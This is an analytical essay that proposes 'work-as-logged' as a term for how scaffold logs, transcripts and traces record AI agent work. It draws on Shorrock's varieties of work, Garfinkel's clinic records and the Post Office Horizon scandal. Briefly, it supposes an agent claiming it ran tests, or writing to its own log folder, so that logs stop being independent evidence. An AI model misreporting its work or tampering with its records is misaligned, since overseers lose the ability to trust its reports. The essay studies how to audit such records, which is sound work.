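# Work-as-logged: what records of AI-performed work show and what they distort

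## How people describe work and what an AI agent leaves on record

Resilience engineering studies how organisations keep working when conditions vary. Ergonomics, an older field, studies how work and working conditions fit the people who do the work. Both distinguish work from accounts of it, such as what a manager thinks happens, what a procedure prescribes and what the worker says afterwards. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools and act on the results. The software around the model usually writes a record during the work, which is a newer kind of account. "Work-as-logged" is a proposed term for the work as it appears in such records, and is not established in either field.

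### Four varieties of work

Steven Shorrock, a psychologist who edits *HindSight*, the safety magazine of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, named four basic varieties of work in a December 2016 blog post. Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019) quotes the post. Work-as-done is the activity itself, in the circumstances where it happens. Work-as-imagined is what people who don't do the work, or aren't doing it now, think it is. Work-as-prescribed is the work as set out in rules, procedures and instructions, and work-as-disclosed is what someone says or writes about it.

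Craig McIlhenny, a urological surgeon, supplied an example that runs through all four in HindSight's *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017). A hospital that uses lasers in its operating theatres must have a risk assessment and a written laser protection policy. That policy is the work-as-prescribed. Its author is normally a laser protection supervisor from a distant site who has no knowledge of local practice, and who tends to write it when the hospital buys a new laser and then never update it. In the work-as-imagined, the theatre team follows the policy to the letter. In the work-as-done, the team develops workarounds wherever the policy is impractical for the way it uses the laser. When the supervisor comes to visit, the team assures him that everyone follows all the rules, and this is the work-as-disclosed. (If there is a laser incident, the team still has to answer for it under the old policy.)

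The laser team knows that its account is false, but people can also misdescribe their work without hiding anything. Ken Spearpoint, a consultant nurse, gives an example in the same HindSight collection. During resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, the practitioners who manage the patient's breathing, usually anaesthetists, almost always deliver too much air or oxygen to the lungs. They know that this is bad for the patient, but they do not intend it, do not notice it at the time, and do not ordinarily recognise it afterwards. An honest interview with the anaesthetist would not have revealed the practice, which came to light through analysis of observational data.

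The varieties often agree. Shorrock's original diagram shows them as overlapping areas, and his later talks name the recurring patterns of overlap. In *Mind the Gap* (Shorrock, 2021), "congruence" means that people do the work as prescribed, whatever others imagine. "Taboo" covers work that people do but do not disclose, and that usually appears neither in the rules nor in other people's idea of the job. His example is intravenous injections. Guidelines require staff to prepare a dose immediately before they give it, but staff under pressure may prepare doses ahead of time or save an unused one for later.

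The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel uses only two of the terms, imagined and done, but in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017) he distinguishes imagining one's own work from imagining other people's. Someone who plans her own day quickly finds out when the plan fails and changes it, but a person planning or judging others' work from another place and time gets little or no such correction. Another of the hospital vignettes illustrates the second case. The rule is that whoever requests an X-ray completes and signs the form, but in theatre the surgeon is scrubbed and sterile, so the anaesthetist often does it. Managers in radiology refused to believe that their own radiographers were letting this happen.

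Hollnagel would treat a gap of this kind as information about how the work gets done. He says the historical answer, from the time-and-motion studies of Taylorism to modern "lean" management, was that the imagined work was right and the actual work was a less effective version of it. He rejects that answer, and he also rejects rewriting the plan until it matches the work, because working conditions keep changing and the work changes with them. A departure from the procedure is therefore not yet evidence of bad work, since it could equally be evidence of a bad procedure, as with the laser.

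### Task and activity

Hollnagel traces the pair of terms to French ergonomics, particularly *L'analyse du travail* by Ombredane and Faverge (1955). Citing a 2006 chapter by Sidney Dekker, he notes that the terms later played an important part in the first discussions of resilience engineering. Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton (2023), in *The importance of understanding work-as-done*, add two sources from 1983. One is a paper by Hollnagel and David Woods. The other, by the French psychologists Jacques Leplat and Jean-Michel Hoc, distinguishes task from activity in a way that goes deeper than the later slogans.

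The French course handout *Tâche* quotes Leplat and Hoc, who define a task as a goal given under determinate conditions, a definition they took from the Soviet psychologist Leontiev. The goal is the end state that the worker has to bring about. The conditions may restrict the states along the way, the operations the worker may use, or the procedure. Together, the goal and conditions make up the prescribed task. What Leplat and Hoc call the effective task consists of the goals and conditions that the worker actually takes into account, which can differ from the prescribed ones. The activity is everything the worker brings to bear in responding to the effective task.

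Leplat and Hoc distinguish the effective task from the activity, though both concern what really happened. The effective task is a model of the activity, which may exist in the worker's head or outside it, for instance in an analyst's write-up. *Traits généraux de l'analyse du travail*, an unsigned French course text, explains how an analyst builds such a model. She starts from the prescribed task and what she knows about how the worker functions, and forms a view of the goals and conditions the worker was responding to. She then compares the predictions that follow from this view with observable traces of the activity, and adjusts the model step by step until it fits. So even a careful description of what somebody did is a hypothesis that its author has fitted to traces.

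It is also narrower than the activity it describes. The handout quotes another French author, Famose, who splits activity into an external part, the movements anyone can see, and an internal part, the mental operations that precede and guide them. An analyst writing up the laser team's workaround might record who stood where and which precaution the team skipped. But the activity also includes a nurse's glance to check that the door was shut and her reason for not bothering with the warning sign, whether or not the analyst records them.

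Hollnagel is inconsistent about whether work-as-done means the work itself or a description of it. In the body of his article, the term refers to "(descriptions of)" how people actually do something, but the summary omits the bracketed words. In *Proxies for work-as-done*, Shorrock (2020) uses the term more strictly, for actual purposeful activity, and writes that practically every attempt to understand work or intervene in it relies on a substitute for that activity. The strict usage is more helpful for anyone who deals with records, because it leaves open how well any given description matches the work.

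### Proxies for work-as-done

Shorrock calls these substitutes proxies, and his list of them has grown. *Work-as-Done, Proxies & Archetypes* (Shorrock, 2024), a set of slides, places nine proxies around work-as-done. Work-as-imagined, work-as-prescribed and work-as-disclosed come from the original four varieties. The other six are work-as-instructed, work-as-simulated, work-as-observed, work-as-measured, work-as-analysed and work-as-judged.

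Three of the additions bear on records, and Shorrock (2023), in *Who Are We to Judge?*, introduces them by example:

- **Work-as-measured.** His example is data logs, which makes this the closest existing relative of work-as-logged. A secondary source, *Types of Work, an Explainer*, offers a definition in words: the quantification or classification of aspects of work, at any grain from overall productivity down to specific actions.
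- **Work-as-observed.** The examples are competency checks and video recordings, so roughly the work as another person watches it, on the spot or later.
- **Work-as-analysed.** Here he gives investigation reports and "just culture algorithms", which are set procedures for deciding how an organisation should treat someone involved in an incident. This is the work as it comes out of somebody's examination of other evidence.

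According to Shorrock, people who have to judge a piece of work judge a picture of what happened, how and why, which they put together from such proxies after the activity is over. He adds that no recording could have kept all of the activity, since much work goes on in the head. He also says that recording is uneven. For example, aircraft have flight deck recorders, but nobody installs a recorder in the office to capture the management decisions that came earlier.

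Thompson and colleagues use the terms differently, presenting video as a way to observe work-as-done directly. In one of their studies, three fixed cameras filmed experienced recruiters interviewing students for a graduate job that did not exist. On Shorrock's list, those interviews would be work-as-simulated, which the researchers studied as work-as-observed. The disagreement is partly about words. Thompson and colleagues are arguing against a discipline that relies heavily on surveys and interviews, and a film of a job interview is plainly closer to the event than a candidate's recollection of it. But the film shows how a recruiter asked a question, not why she chose it, and by Leplat and Hoc's definition her choosing was part of the activity.

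### One short task through an agent's loop

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It cannot open a file by itself, and it does not retain any memory of the job from one call to the next, so anything that is to influence its next output must be in its next input. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can handle in one call. An ordinary program called the scaffold assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and usually writes the log. A tool call is the model's request for the scaffold to run a command, a search or another program.

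A shop manager asks an agent on her computer how many of the orders in the file orders.csv are refunds. The scaffold places her question after a block of standing instructions and a list of the available tools, one of which runs commands. It sends all of this text to the model server, the machine that runs the model, which often belongs to another company. The model first generates its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Here it might write that the file could be long and that a command would count faster than reading. Then it generates a tool call, a short piece of structured text that contains the name of the tool and the command to run, in this case one that counts the lines containing the word "refund". When the model finishes this output, the command has not yet run.

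The scaffold now extracts the tool call from the output and checks that its settings allow the command. (Some scaffolds stop here and wait for the user's approval.) The scaffold then passes the command to the operating system, which starts the counting program. The program prints 41 and exits. The scaffold adds the tool call and the result to the end of the earlier text and sends all of it back to the server. This time the model generates a sentence saying that the file contains 41 refunds, with no tool call. Because there is no tool call, the scaffold ends the loop and shows the manager the sentence.

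Which entries this leaves behind depends on how each program is built and configured. A common arrangement would be the following:

| Moment | Program that writes the entry | What the entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| The manager submits her question | Scaffold | The question and the time |
| The model finishes its first output | Model server | Time, customer account, model version, number of tokens in and out |
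| The first output reaches the scaffold | Scaffold | The tool call, and the chain of thought if the server sends it |
| The counting program starts | Operating system, if an administrator has switched on this kind of auditing | The command, the user account, the start time |
| The counting program exits | Scaffold | The result, 41, and often a code for success or failure |
| The model finishes its second output | Model server | The same fields as for the first |
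| The second output reaches the scaffold | Scaffold | The sentence that the manager sees |

The model does not appear in the middle column because it generates text, and other programs store that text or facts about it. The counting program is missing too, because a simple utility of this kind prints its result and keeps no log. If the operating system writes an entry, it will normally list the manager's account, since the scaffold runs under it. Some scaffolds write each entry as the event occurs, while others hold the entries in memory and save them together when the run ends. The time on a tool result may be when the result came back, which for a slow command can be long after the command began.

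The older terms carry over to this job without much strain. The standing instructions and the permission settings are work-as-prescribed. The manager's idea of what went on, perhaps of something going through her orders one by one, is work-as-imagined, and the sentence about 41 refunds is work-as-disclosed. Work-as-done is the model's computation and the scaffold's handling of it, together with the run of the counting program on that file as it stood at that moment. (A line that reads "refund refused" would have counted towards the 41. Whether the manager wanted it to is another matter.)

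People use the words log, transcript and trace loosely for all the records in the table, but each tracks something different. A log tracks a running program, which adds timestamped entries as events happen. The scaffold, the server and the operating system each keep their own log, with its own fields and clock. The scaffold's log may include events that never become part of the model's input, such as a dropped connection and a retry.

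A transcript is the stored sequence of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results. Someone who reads the manager's transcript from the top will find her question, the tool call, the 41 and the closing sentence, in that order. In a job with hundreds of tool calls, the text can outgrow the context window. Many scaffolds then summarise or drop the older parts before the next call, so a full transcript on disk will contain more than the model's latest input did.

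A trace is a set of linked, timed entries that follows one task through several programs. When the manager submits her question, the scaffold gives the task an identifying number and sends it with each request it makes. Every program with the necessary code copies the number into its own entry, along with a start time, an end time and a pointer to the parent entry. An engineer can then lay the entries out as a tree. For example, the top entry might show that the whole question took six seconds, and the entries under it that the first model call took three and a half seconds, the command a few hundredths of a second and the second model call two seconds. A trace may hold only names and durations like these, and none of the text. It also extends only as far as programs pass the number on. The counting program has no code for that, so it appears in the trace only through the entry that the scaffold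 writes for the command.

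## What work-as-logged means and why a record is not an observation

Work-as-logged is the work as it appears in records that software writes while the work goes on. These records include the scaffold's log, the model server's log, the operating system's audit entries, the transcript and the trace. An incident report that an engineer compiles from them is not work-as-logged, because a person writes it afterwards, and it would be work-as-analysed on Shorrock's list.

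One item in a transcript can be both work-as-disclosed and work-as-logged. When the agent tells the shop manager that her file contains 41 refunds, that statement is work-as-disclosed. The scaffold's entry, which records that the model produced the statement at a certain time, is work-as-logged. The entry can be accurate even if the statement is false. Someone who finds the statement in a log and treats the 41 refunds as a logged fact is mistaken, because the entry records only that the model made the claim.

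### Whether the term is needed

The term "work-as-logged" is not among the nine proxies on Shorrock's 2024 slides. That absence alone does not justify a new label, and two of the listed proxies might already cover what the term describes.

The nearer one is work-as-measured, the numbers or classes that people put on aspects of work, since his own example of it is data logs. From the manager's log somebody could compute one tool call, six seconds and no errors, and a dashboard with those three figures would be work-as-measured. The log also holds the command itself, so its reader could notice the problem with "refund refused", which a reader of the dashboard could not. The two kinds of account also go wrong differently. A measurement can be an accurate count of something that nobody should care about, whereas a log can lack an entry, or carry a time that means something other than the reader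 supposes. Merging the terms would hide the step between them, where someone decides what to count. (At the edges the distinction is thin. A trace that holds only names and durations is hardly more than a set of measurements.)

Work-as-logged differs from the other candidate, work-as-disclosed, because a scaffold doesn't tailor its entries to a reader. *Types of Work, an Explainer* uses work-as-disclosed interchangeably with work-as-reported, and notes that workers' accounts may depend on what they believe they should communicate to others. A scaffold's code writes the same fields whoever will read them. The engineer who chose those fields may have had an audience in mind, but she chose them before the job existed and could not adapt them to how it turned out.

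Merging the log with disclosure would cause a bigger problem. If an agent tells its user that it ran the tests, the user can check by looking for the test command in the scaffold's log. If both count as disclosure, that check becomes a comparison of two statements from the same source. However, logs vary in how independent they are of the agent. If the agent can write to the folder where the scaffold keeps its log, or if one field of the log holds a summary that the model generated, that part of the log is disclosure.

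Archivists have long disagreed about what a record is, but one of their definitions fits software rather well. Yeo (2007), in *Concepts of Record (1)*, defines records as lasting representations of activities, made by a participant, an observer or someone authorised to act for either. He allows that the maker may be a device, and that the activity may be one that a machine performs on human instructions. Because a record must last, a speedometer reading does not count, and the clicks of a Geiger counter are, in his view, evidence of radioactivity but not a record of it. A log entry is roughly such a click, timestamped and saved to disk. Yeo (2008), in *Concepts of Record (2)*, adds that archivists have typical records in mind and that other records resemble these less closely. A file of machine-written lines is presumably less typical than a letter or a set of minutes, but it meets the definition.

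### What an observer can do that a log cannot

Thompson and colleagues treat video as direct observation of work, and they extend that view to organisational documents and metrics. Much everyday trust in logs seems to rest on the same idea, that because the software recorded what happened at the time, reading the log amounts to watching the work afterwards.

An observer sitting next to the shop manager's computer can pursue questions she hadn't planned to ask. She sees the command go by, wonders whether the file includes last year's orders, and opens it. She notices a second file, orders_old.csv, and asks the manager which one she meant. A log can't pursue new questions, because whoever wrote the logging code had to decide in advance which events to record and which fields to include. If there is no field for the date the file last changed, someone reading the log a week later can't get that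 date from it, however much it matters by then. The reader can ask the agent, but the answer will be a new piece of text, and so more disclosure.

Heath and Luff (2009), in *Documents and professional practice*, open a chapter on clinical records with a passage about the same predicament in rule-making. People who set general standards in advance, for use without further direction, are partly ignorant of the facts that will come up. Designing a log means setting standards of this kind. *Making work visible*, by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016; first published in 1995), treats representations of work as interpretations, including those people create from inside the work. With a log, the interpreting happens before the agent starts, because someone has already written their idea of what counts as a step into the code.

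Suchman (1983), drawing on research in offices, holds that written procedures are always incomplete, and that working out what a procedure means in a particular case is part of carrying it out. For example, someone counting refunds may have to decide whether a refused refund counts. A log with one entry per step of the procedure would contain "count refunds" and a status, but not how that question was decided. *Practice and its Overflows* (Suchman, 2011) finds that in an airport's coordination centre, the schedule that staff use to order their work also prescribes what the result should be. Similarly, if a scaffold logs progress against a plan, its entries may reflect the plan as much as the work.

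An old attempt to use clinic files for research shows how far fixed categories limit later questions. In *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, the German translation of a 1967 chapter, Garfinkel (2000) describes how sociologists tried to find out what criteria a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles used to select applicants for treatment. They had free access to the folders and added their own form to each one to track the patient's dealings with the staff. They soon required coders to have a degree in sociology and let them infer what the folders did not state.

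Across 661 cases, the coders could read the patient's sex directly from the folder in 99.5 per cent, and the identity of the clinician at the intake interview in 99.7 per cent. They found nothing about the patient's occupation in 55.6 per cent of the folders. They could read whether the staff had planned or improvised the intake conference in only 9.6 per cent of cases, and inferred it in another 45.8 per cent, sometimes with little confidence. They dropped other items, including how many appointments a patient missed and how often the patient came, because the folders had too little information.

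The gaps follow a pattern. The records nearly always show who saw the patient, but often not how the clinic reached its decisions. Garfinkel explains this partly by the effort of collecting the information. Staff can note a patient's sex and age at a glance, but they need an interview to get an employment history. They also have to collect the information for purposes that nobody can yet name, so the question is whether it will turn out to have been worth the effort. Logging an agent's work raises the same question, and the answers are probably just as uneven. A model server's log reliably records token counts, presumably because the provider bills by the token.

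### What a missing entry means

A blank space for occupation in a clinic folder could mean that the patient had none, that nobody asked, or that somebody asked and did not write down the answer. A log often lacks even the blank space. If the manager finds no entry in which she approved the command, the scaffold may never have requested her approval, or it may have requested it but does not log approvals.

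How strongly a missing entry suggests that an act did not happen depends on coverage, and in simple cases one can calculate this. Let $c$ be the share of acts of some kind for which the program writes an entry, and suppose that it never writes one for an act that did not happen. By Bayes' rule, finding no entry multiplies the odds that the act did not happen by $1/(1-c)$. The odds rise a hundredfold if $c$ is 0.99, double if $c$ is 0.5, and do not change if $c$ is zero.

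The value of $c$ does not appear in the log, so someone has to get it elsewhere, either by reading the logging code or by having the agent perform known acts and counting the entries. It can also vary from act to act. If a crash stops both the job and the logging, coverage is worst for the moments an investigator cares about.

Readers who were not present tend to check whether a record is complete rather than whether it is accurate. The sociologist Stanley Raffel found this among administrators in *Records as Phenomena*, a study of medical records in a large hospital. He explains that the administrators had not been at the bedside, and could judge completeness from the record alone, without adding an opinion of their own. Similarly, a reader of logs can check that the entry numbers run without a gap and that every tool call has a result, but neither check shows whether the command did what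 the entry suggests.

### When the recorder takes part in the work

Raffel also says that people want an event to produce its record without the record or the recorder producing the event. This requires an observer whose presence makes no difference.

An agent's scaffold is nowhere near this ideal, because it carries out part of the work that it logs. Suppose it shortens any tool output above a certain length, and does this before it stores the output. Then the model received the shortened text and the log holds the shortened text, so the two agree perfectly. The log is right about what the model had to go on and wrong about what the program printed, and no comparison among the scaffold's own files will bring this out. The operating system's audit entry for the same command comes closer to what Raffel describes, since a separate program writes it and the agent's loop ordinarily runs the same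 way without it. (It doesn't hold the output either, so it would not help with this particular fault.)

Garfinkel found a similar entanglement among people. The clinicians were reporting on themselves, and the reporting was part of how the clinic ran from day to day. They also knew that somebody might use a folder to check up on them, though not when or for what purpose. He argues that staff put the folder together knowing they might one day have to present their dealings with the patient as having been in order. Berg and Bowker (1997), in *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record*, go further and describe the record as a central element in rewriting the history of the patient's body. That claim is contentious when made about a body, but it is almost literally true of an agent, because the scaffold sends the stored text back to the model as the input for its next step.

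### Accidental loss and structural distortion

Some faults in a record are accidental, such as entries lost when a disk fills up or a connection drops. These losses are scattered, and a backup copy can usually restore the missing entries.

A structural distortion is an error that recurs because of how a person or program makes the record. The operating system's entries for the refund job list the manager's account as the user who ran the command, and they will do so on every later run. A thousand of these logs are no better evidence of who acted than one, because each contains the same error.

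Garfinkel calls the clinic's version "normal, natural troubles". They arise because staff follow the clinic's rules of good practice, not because they neglect them. He found these troubles persistent and similar across clinics. When researchers try to correct one, they discover that many other practices depend on it. Money for more clerks would not remove them. Hospital nurses' notes are another example. According to Ngin, in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, most of nurses' administrative documents go into the patient's medical record, but most of their clinical notes do not, although the nurses find the clinical notes more useful. Estimates of nursing work based on medical records will therefore consistently miss the same part of that work.

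Because these distortions are regular, a reader who knows the rule behind one can often correct for it, as with a clock that is always eleven minutes slow. Sometimes the only possible correction is to read the record more broadly. A reader who knows how the scaffold runs will take the manager's name in the user field to mean "the manager, or any program running under her account". This avoids a false belief, but the reader still can't tell whether the manager or a program acted.

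### Selective observers and scientific instruments

This account may be too generous to observers. They look at one thing and miss another, and people behave differently in front of them, as the laser team did with its visiting supervisor. Raffel quotes a methods textbook by Selltiz and colleagues on an advantage of records, which is that the researcher does not need the cooperation of the people in them. That is a fair point, and for many questions, such as whether an agent ran a certain command more than 200 times last month, a log is far better than any observer. The argument rests on observers' ability to correct their view while they can still check the facts, not on their seeing more accurately.

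A person who watches an agent work live on a screen reads more or less the same text that the scaffold stores in the log. Her advantage over someone who reads the log a week later is that she can stop the agent and open orders.csv to see what it contains at that moment.

Philosophers of science raise a more direct objection, since scientists routinely call instrument readings observations. Dudley Shapere argued in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982) that astrophysicists were right to speak of directly observing the core of the Sun. Their instrument was a tank of cleaning fluid at the bottom of a mine, in which neutrinos from the Sun occasionally turned a chlorine atom into argon. On his account, an observation requires information that travels from the object without interference to a suitable receptor, which need not be a human eye.

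If Shapere is right, a log entry can be an observation too. It is reasonable to accept this, as long as we specify what was observed. The receptor is a line of logging code, and the fact that reaches it without interference is that the program got to that line. Physicists can use argon to draw conclusions about the Sun because they have a tested theory of the stages in between. There are also several stages between "the scaffold received a success code" and "the agent counted the refunds", and nobody has tested whether the word "refund" picks out the refunds in this shop's file, which is one of those stages.

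James Bogen and James Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena, from *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), suits logs better. Their example is the melting point of lead. A scientist observes many thermometer readings, which scatter a little, and infers the melting point from them without observing it. The readings are data, and the melting point is the phenomenon. Log entries would then be data from which a reader infers the work. The fit is imperfect, because phenomena in their sense are stable and recur under the right conditions. A tendency of a certain type of agent to miscount refunds in files with a notes column could be a phenomenon, but what one agent did last Tuesday doesn't qualify because it happened only once.

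### When the text is the work

For an AI agent, the record and the work may not be separate things, although this section has so far treated them that way. Edward Higgs made a similar argument about paper records at a conference in Stockholm in 1996. When a sailor's widow writes to ask for a pension, he argued, her letter is the plea itself, not a later record of it. Yeo discusses this example and adds that computers have made such cases common. At a cash machine, the customer sends data that carries out the transaction and then serves as its record. Yeo (2010) later used speech act theory, the study of how people do things by saying them, to argue that records have performative characteristics.

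The record of a tool call seems to be identical to the call itself, because the scaffold stores the same model-generated text that led it to run the command. If the work consists of text going in and text coming out, then a complete transcript of both would seem to be the work itself.

Yeo replies to Higgs that a letter normally does its job when someone sends it and someone else receives it, not merely by existing. Sending and receiving happen at a particular time, but the text remains afterwards. If the widow had left her letter in a drawer, it would contain the same words, but she would have asked nobody for anything. Likewise, if the scaffold crashes after storing a tool call but before running it, the transcript looks exactly as it would if the scaffold had crashed just after running it.

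That is enough to show that transcript and work are different things, but it leaves open how much of the work a transcript fixes. For an agent the answer is a remarkable amount. At each step, the model assigns a score $z_i$ to every token $i$ that could come next, and the server turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice is. At a high temperature, low-scoring tokens are chosen more often, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring token approaches one. In exact arithmetic, the scores would depend only on the input tokens and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training.

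So anyone who has the model's weights and settings can calculate the probabilities of the next token from a complete transcript, one that includes the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and any reasoning text. Stored transcripts are often incomplete. But a complete one contains all the information the model had beyond its weights, and no clinic folder comes close to recording that much of what the people involved knew. The widow's letter also left out a great deal that she knew about her situation.

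The transcript does not include the computation between input and output, nearly all of which the server discards. Nobody can tell from a stored token whether the model nearly chose another one, or what in the input decided the choice. The reasoning text does not fill this gap by itself because it is also output, and only experiments can establish whether it matches what determined the answer.

The transcript also leaves out the state of the world. It contains the "41" but not orders.csv, or the fact that a bookkeeping program was adding lines to the file at that moment. This hardly matters when the agent's job is to write a poem, because the text is the product, but when the job involves files, money or other people's computers, the transcript lacks most of what people will later want to know.

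### Why a replay is a new performance

Running the step again from the same text may not recover what is missing, because a model can produce different outputs from the same input even at temperature zero, where the formula leaves nothing to chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test of this. The researchers gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and had it generate 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which came up 78 times. All thousand outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

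The cause was rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A busy server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers. This shifts the tokens' scores very slightly, so when two tokens are almost level, a different one may be chosen. The texts then diverge, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. One user's output therefore depended on how many other people were using the server at the time, which a transcript does not record.

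The researchers then rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all thousand texts came out identical. The variation therefore came from ordinary server software, and an operator can remove it if slower output is acceptable. This supports the view that the text is the work. An operator who runs such software and has kept the exact weights and settings could recompute a past step, including the arithmetic that the server discarded. A customer of a commercial model usually can't do this because they don't have access to the weights.

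Even an exact recomputation would not reproduce the original job. If the agent runs its command again, it runs it on today's version of the file. If the job included an email to a supplier, the supplier gets a second email. An engineer can avoid this by feeding the model the stored tool results instead of running the tools. This is a good way to test the model's part of the job, but it doesn't check whether the old "41" was right. A mismatch between the replay and the transcript therefore doesn't prove the transcript wrong, nor does a match prove that the file held 41 refunds.

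### Seven features, and what "faithful" means for each

The same file can be nearly as good as the work in one respect and useless in another, so a single verdict on its accuracy would mean little. Yeo considers a representation accurate when the properties and relationships it expresses match those of its object as fully as the representational system allows. On its own, this standard is too lenient for logs, because a log with no field for effects would pass despite being unable to record them. It is better to assess seven features separately, including omission.

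| Feature | The record is faithful when | How the refund job's records could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Act | It identifies the operation that took place, and not only a request for it | The scaffold stores the tool call and crashes before running it |
| Order and time | The entries follow the order of events, and each time belongs to the moment a reader would suppose | The time on a slow command is the time when its result came back |
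| Actor | It identifies the person, agent or program that performed the act | The operating system lists the manager's account |
| Information the actor had | It holds what the actor had available at that step, without additions or cuts | The transcript on disk includes older text that the scaffold had already dropped from the model's input |
| Reason | It identifies what led the actor to do this and not something else | The reasoning text mentions speed, but something else in the input tipped the choice |
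| Effect | It identifies what the act changed or found out | The success code is correct, and the 41 includes refused refunds |
| Omissions | A reader can tell which kinds of event the record leaves out | The scaffold does not log approvals, and nothing in its documentation mentions this |

Judging any of these requires a second source, meaning evidence about the work that does not derive from the record being tested. To check the effect, a saved copy of orders.csv would work, but a summary of the transcript or a chart made from that summary would not. Yeo describes chains like this, in which one representation stands for another, and expects every link to add some distortion. The second source must also be independent for the specific feature being checked. The operating system's log is a good second source on whether the command started, but it may not be one on who started it, because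 it may show only the account under which the scaffold runs.

The reason is the hardest feature to check, for people as well as machines. The widow didn't explain in her letter why she stressed some parts of her situation and not others, and nobody can ask her now. With a model, researchers can at least change the input and see whether the answer changes.

A log can be faithful about its omissions even when it has many. If a log leaves out every file the agent read and this is documented, nobody who checks the documentation will be misled. A log that misses one read in fifty without notice records far more, but someone will eventually take a gap as proof that the agent never opened the file.

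## Horizon accounts taken as proof of what postmasters did

The British Post Office's use of its Horizon computer system is the best-documented case of an organisation treating a software record of people's work as proof of what they did. Sub-postmasters (here called postmasters) run local branches under contract. From 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, which the IT company Fujitsu operated. If the cash in a branch fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office required the postmaster to pay the difference, and it prosecuted many postmasters for theft or false accounting.

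Nearly 600 current and former postmasters sued, and the High Court held a trial on Horizon's reliability in 2019. In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, Fraser (2019) had to choose between two explanations of the shortfalls. The claimants blamed Horizon, and the Post Office blamed their carelessness, fault or crime. The judgment, republished by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), compares the system's accounts with engineers' notes, other databases and the testimony of people who were at the counter.

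### How a shortfall arose

When a customer paid a phone bill and bought stamps, the postmaster or an assistant pressed icons on the terminal to put both items in a "basket", then took the money. Horizon was designed to store a basket only if the items and the payment added up to zero. This check guarded against half-recorded sales, but it would not catch a complete entry that the software stored twice, because each copy would add up to zero.

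Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, lists three sources of Horizon entries other than the counter. The Post Office sent "transaction corrections" for the postmaster to accept on screen. Sales from separate systems, such as the lottery terminals, came in as "transaction acknowledgements", which the postmaster could not reject. Fujitsu could also insert entries itself, which did not need the postmaster's acceptance.

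Every four or five weeks the branch had to balance. Horizon took the opening cash, $O$, and added the change it had recorded for each transaction, $r_i$. The postmaster counted the cash in the branch, which was the same opening sum plus the changes that had really happened, $a_i$. If the opening sum and the count were both right, the discrepancy was

$$D = \left(O + \sum_i a_i\right) - \left(O + \sum_i r_i\right) = \sum_i (a_i - r_i)$$

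If somebody takes £500 from the drawer, the cash falls by £500 and Horizon records nothing, so $D$ is −£500. $D$ is also −£500 if the software records a £500 receipt that never happened, so nobody can tell from $D$ alone whether the cause was theft or a software error. *Drop and Go Bug*, a Post Office legal note in the Inquiry's collection, describes one such software error, in which a £100 phone top-up timed out in the branch and did not appear to complete, but went into the branch accounts as successful.

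A postmaster with a shortfall could not start the next accounting period until she had paid it or asked for time to pay. Alan Bates, the lead claimant, refused to do either. He told Computer Weekly that he had traced most of one shortfall to duplicated entries but could not explain the remaining £1,000 or so. He carried that amount forward because he thought resetting the balance to zero would mean accepting Horizon's figures. Other postmasters declared cash they did not have to close the period. This appeared to be false accounting, even if the original shortfall existed only in the software.

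The Post Office sometimes did very little to investigate shortfalls. The Inquiry document *Post Office Group Litigation* quotes an earlier judgment on the case of a Mrs Stubbs, whose MP had obtained the promise of a full investigation. On the evidence at trial, this seems to have consisted of Fujitsu's assertion that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". In July 2016 the Post Office's solicitors still wrote that investigations had consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty in branches.

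### £8,000 sent and £32,000 received

Places too small for a full-time branch often had an "outreach" branch, open for perhaps half a day a week in a van or village hall. The postmaster of a nearby core branch ran it and supplied its cash. In October 2015 the postmistress of Dalmellington moved £8,000 from her core branch to an outreach branch, but Horizon recorded that £32,000 had arrived.

The cause was a fault in the way Horizon logged people on and off. If it logged a user out before she had fully logged on, one script failed to close another and left it on a list of unfinished processes. The user could then log on again, enter the incoming cash by hand and print a receipt. Horizon should then have moved on to a different screen, but because something was still on the list, it treated the delivery as unfinished and showed the same screen again, with the Enter key active. The Dalmellington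 postmistress pressed Enter three more times. In an incident update published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Fujitsu engineer Anne Chambers explained that a user who saw the screen again was likely to press Enter and duplicate the delivery, possibly several times.

| | Core branch | Outreach branch |
|---|---|---|
| Change in actual cash | −£8,000 | +£8,000 |
| Change that Horizon recorded | −£8,000 | +£32,000 |
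| Discrepancy | £0 | −£24,000 |

Fraser's appendix describes the £32,000 as leaving the core branch. This looks like a slip. If the outgoing entry had repeated, the core branch would have had £24,000 more than Horizon expected, and there would have been no deficit at the outreach branch. *The Dalmellington Error in Horizon*, another document in the Inquiry's collection, describes a repeated inward entry and a deficit at the outreach branch, as in the table.

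The postmistress reported the problem to the Post Office's helpline on 8 October and contacted her union representative the same day, according to the draft Post Office briefing *CWU and alleged Horizon Errors*. The helpline checked the steps with her and concluded that she had made no error, according to Fujitsu's *Peak Incident Management System Report*. Fujitsu then searched its files for other cash pouches with duplicate identification numbers and found 112 possible cases since 2010. According to its annual figures, 96 of them occurred before 2015, and none of those had led to a call to its specialist support team.

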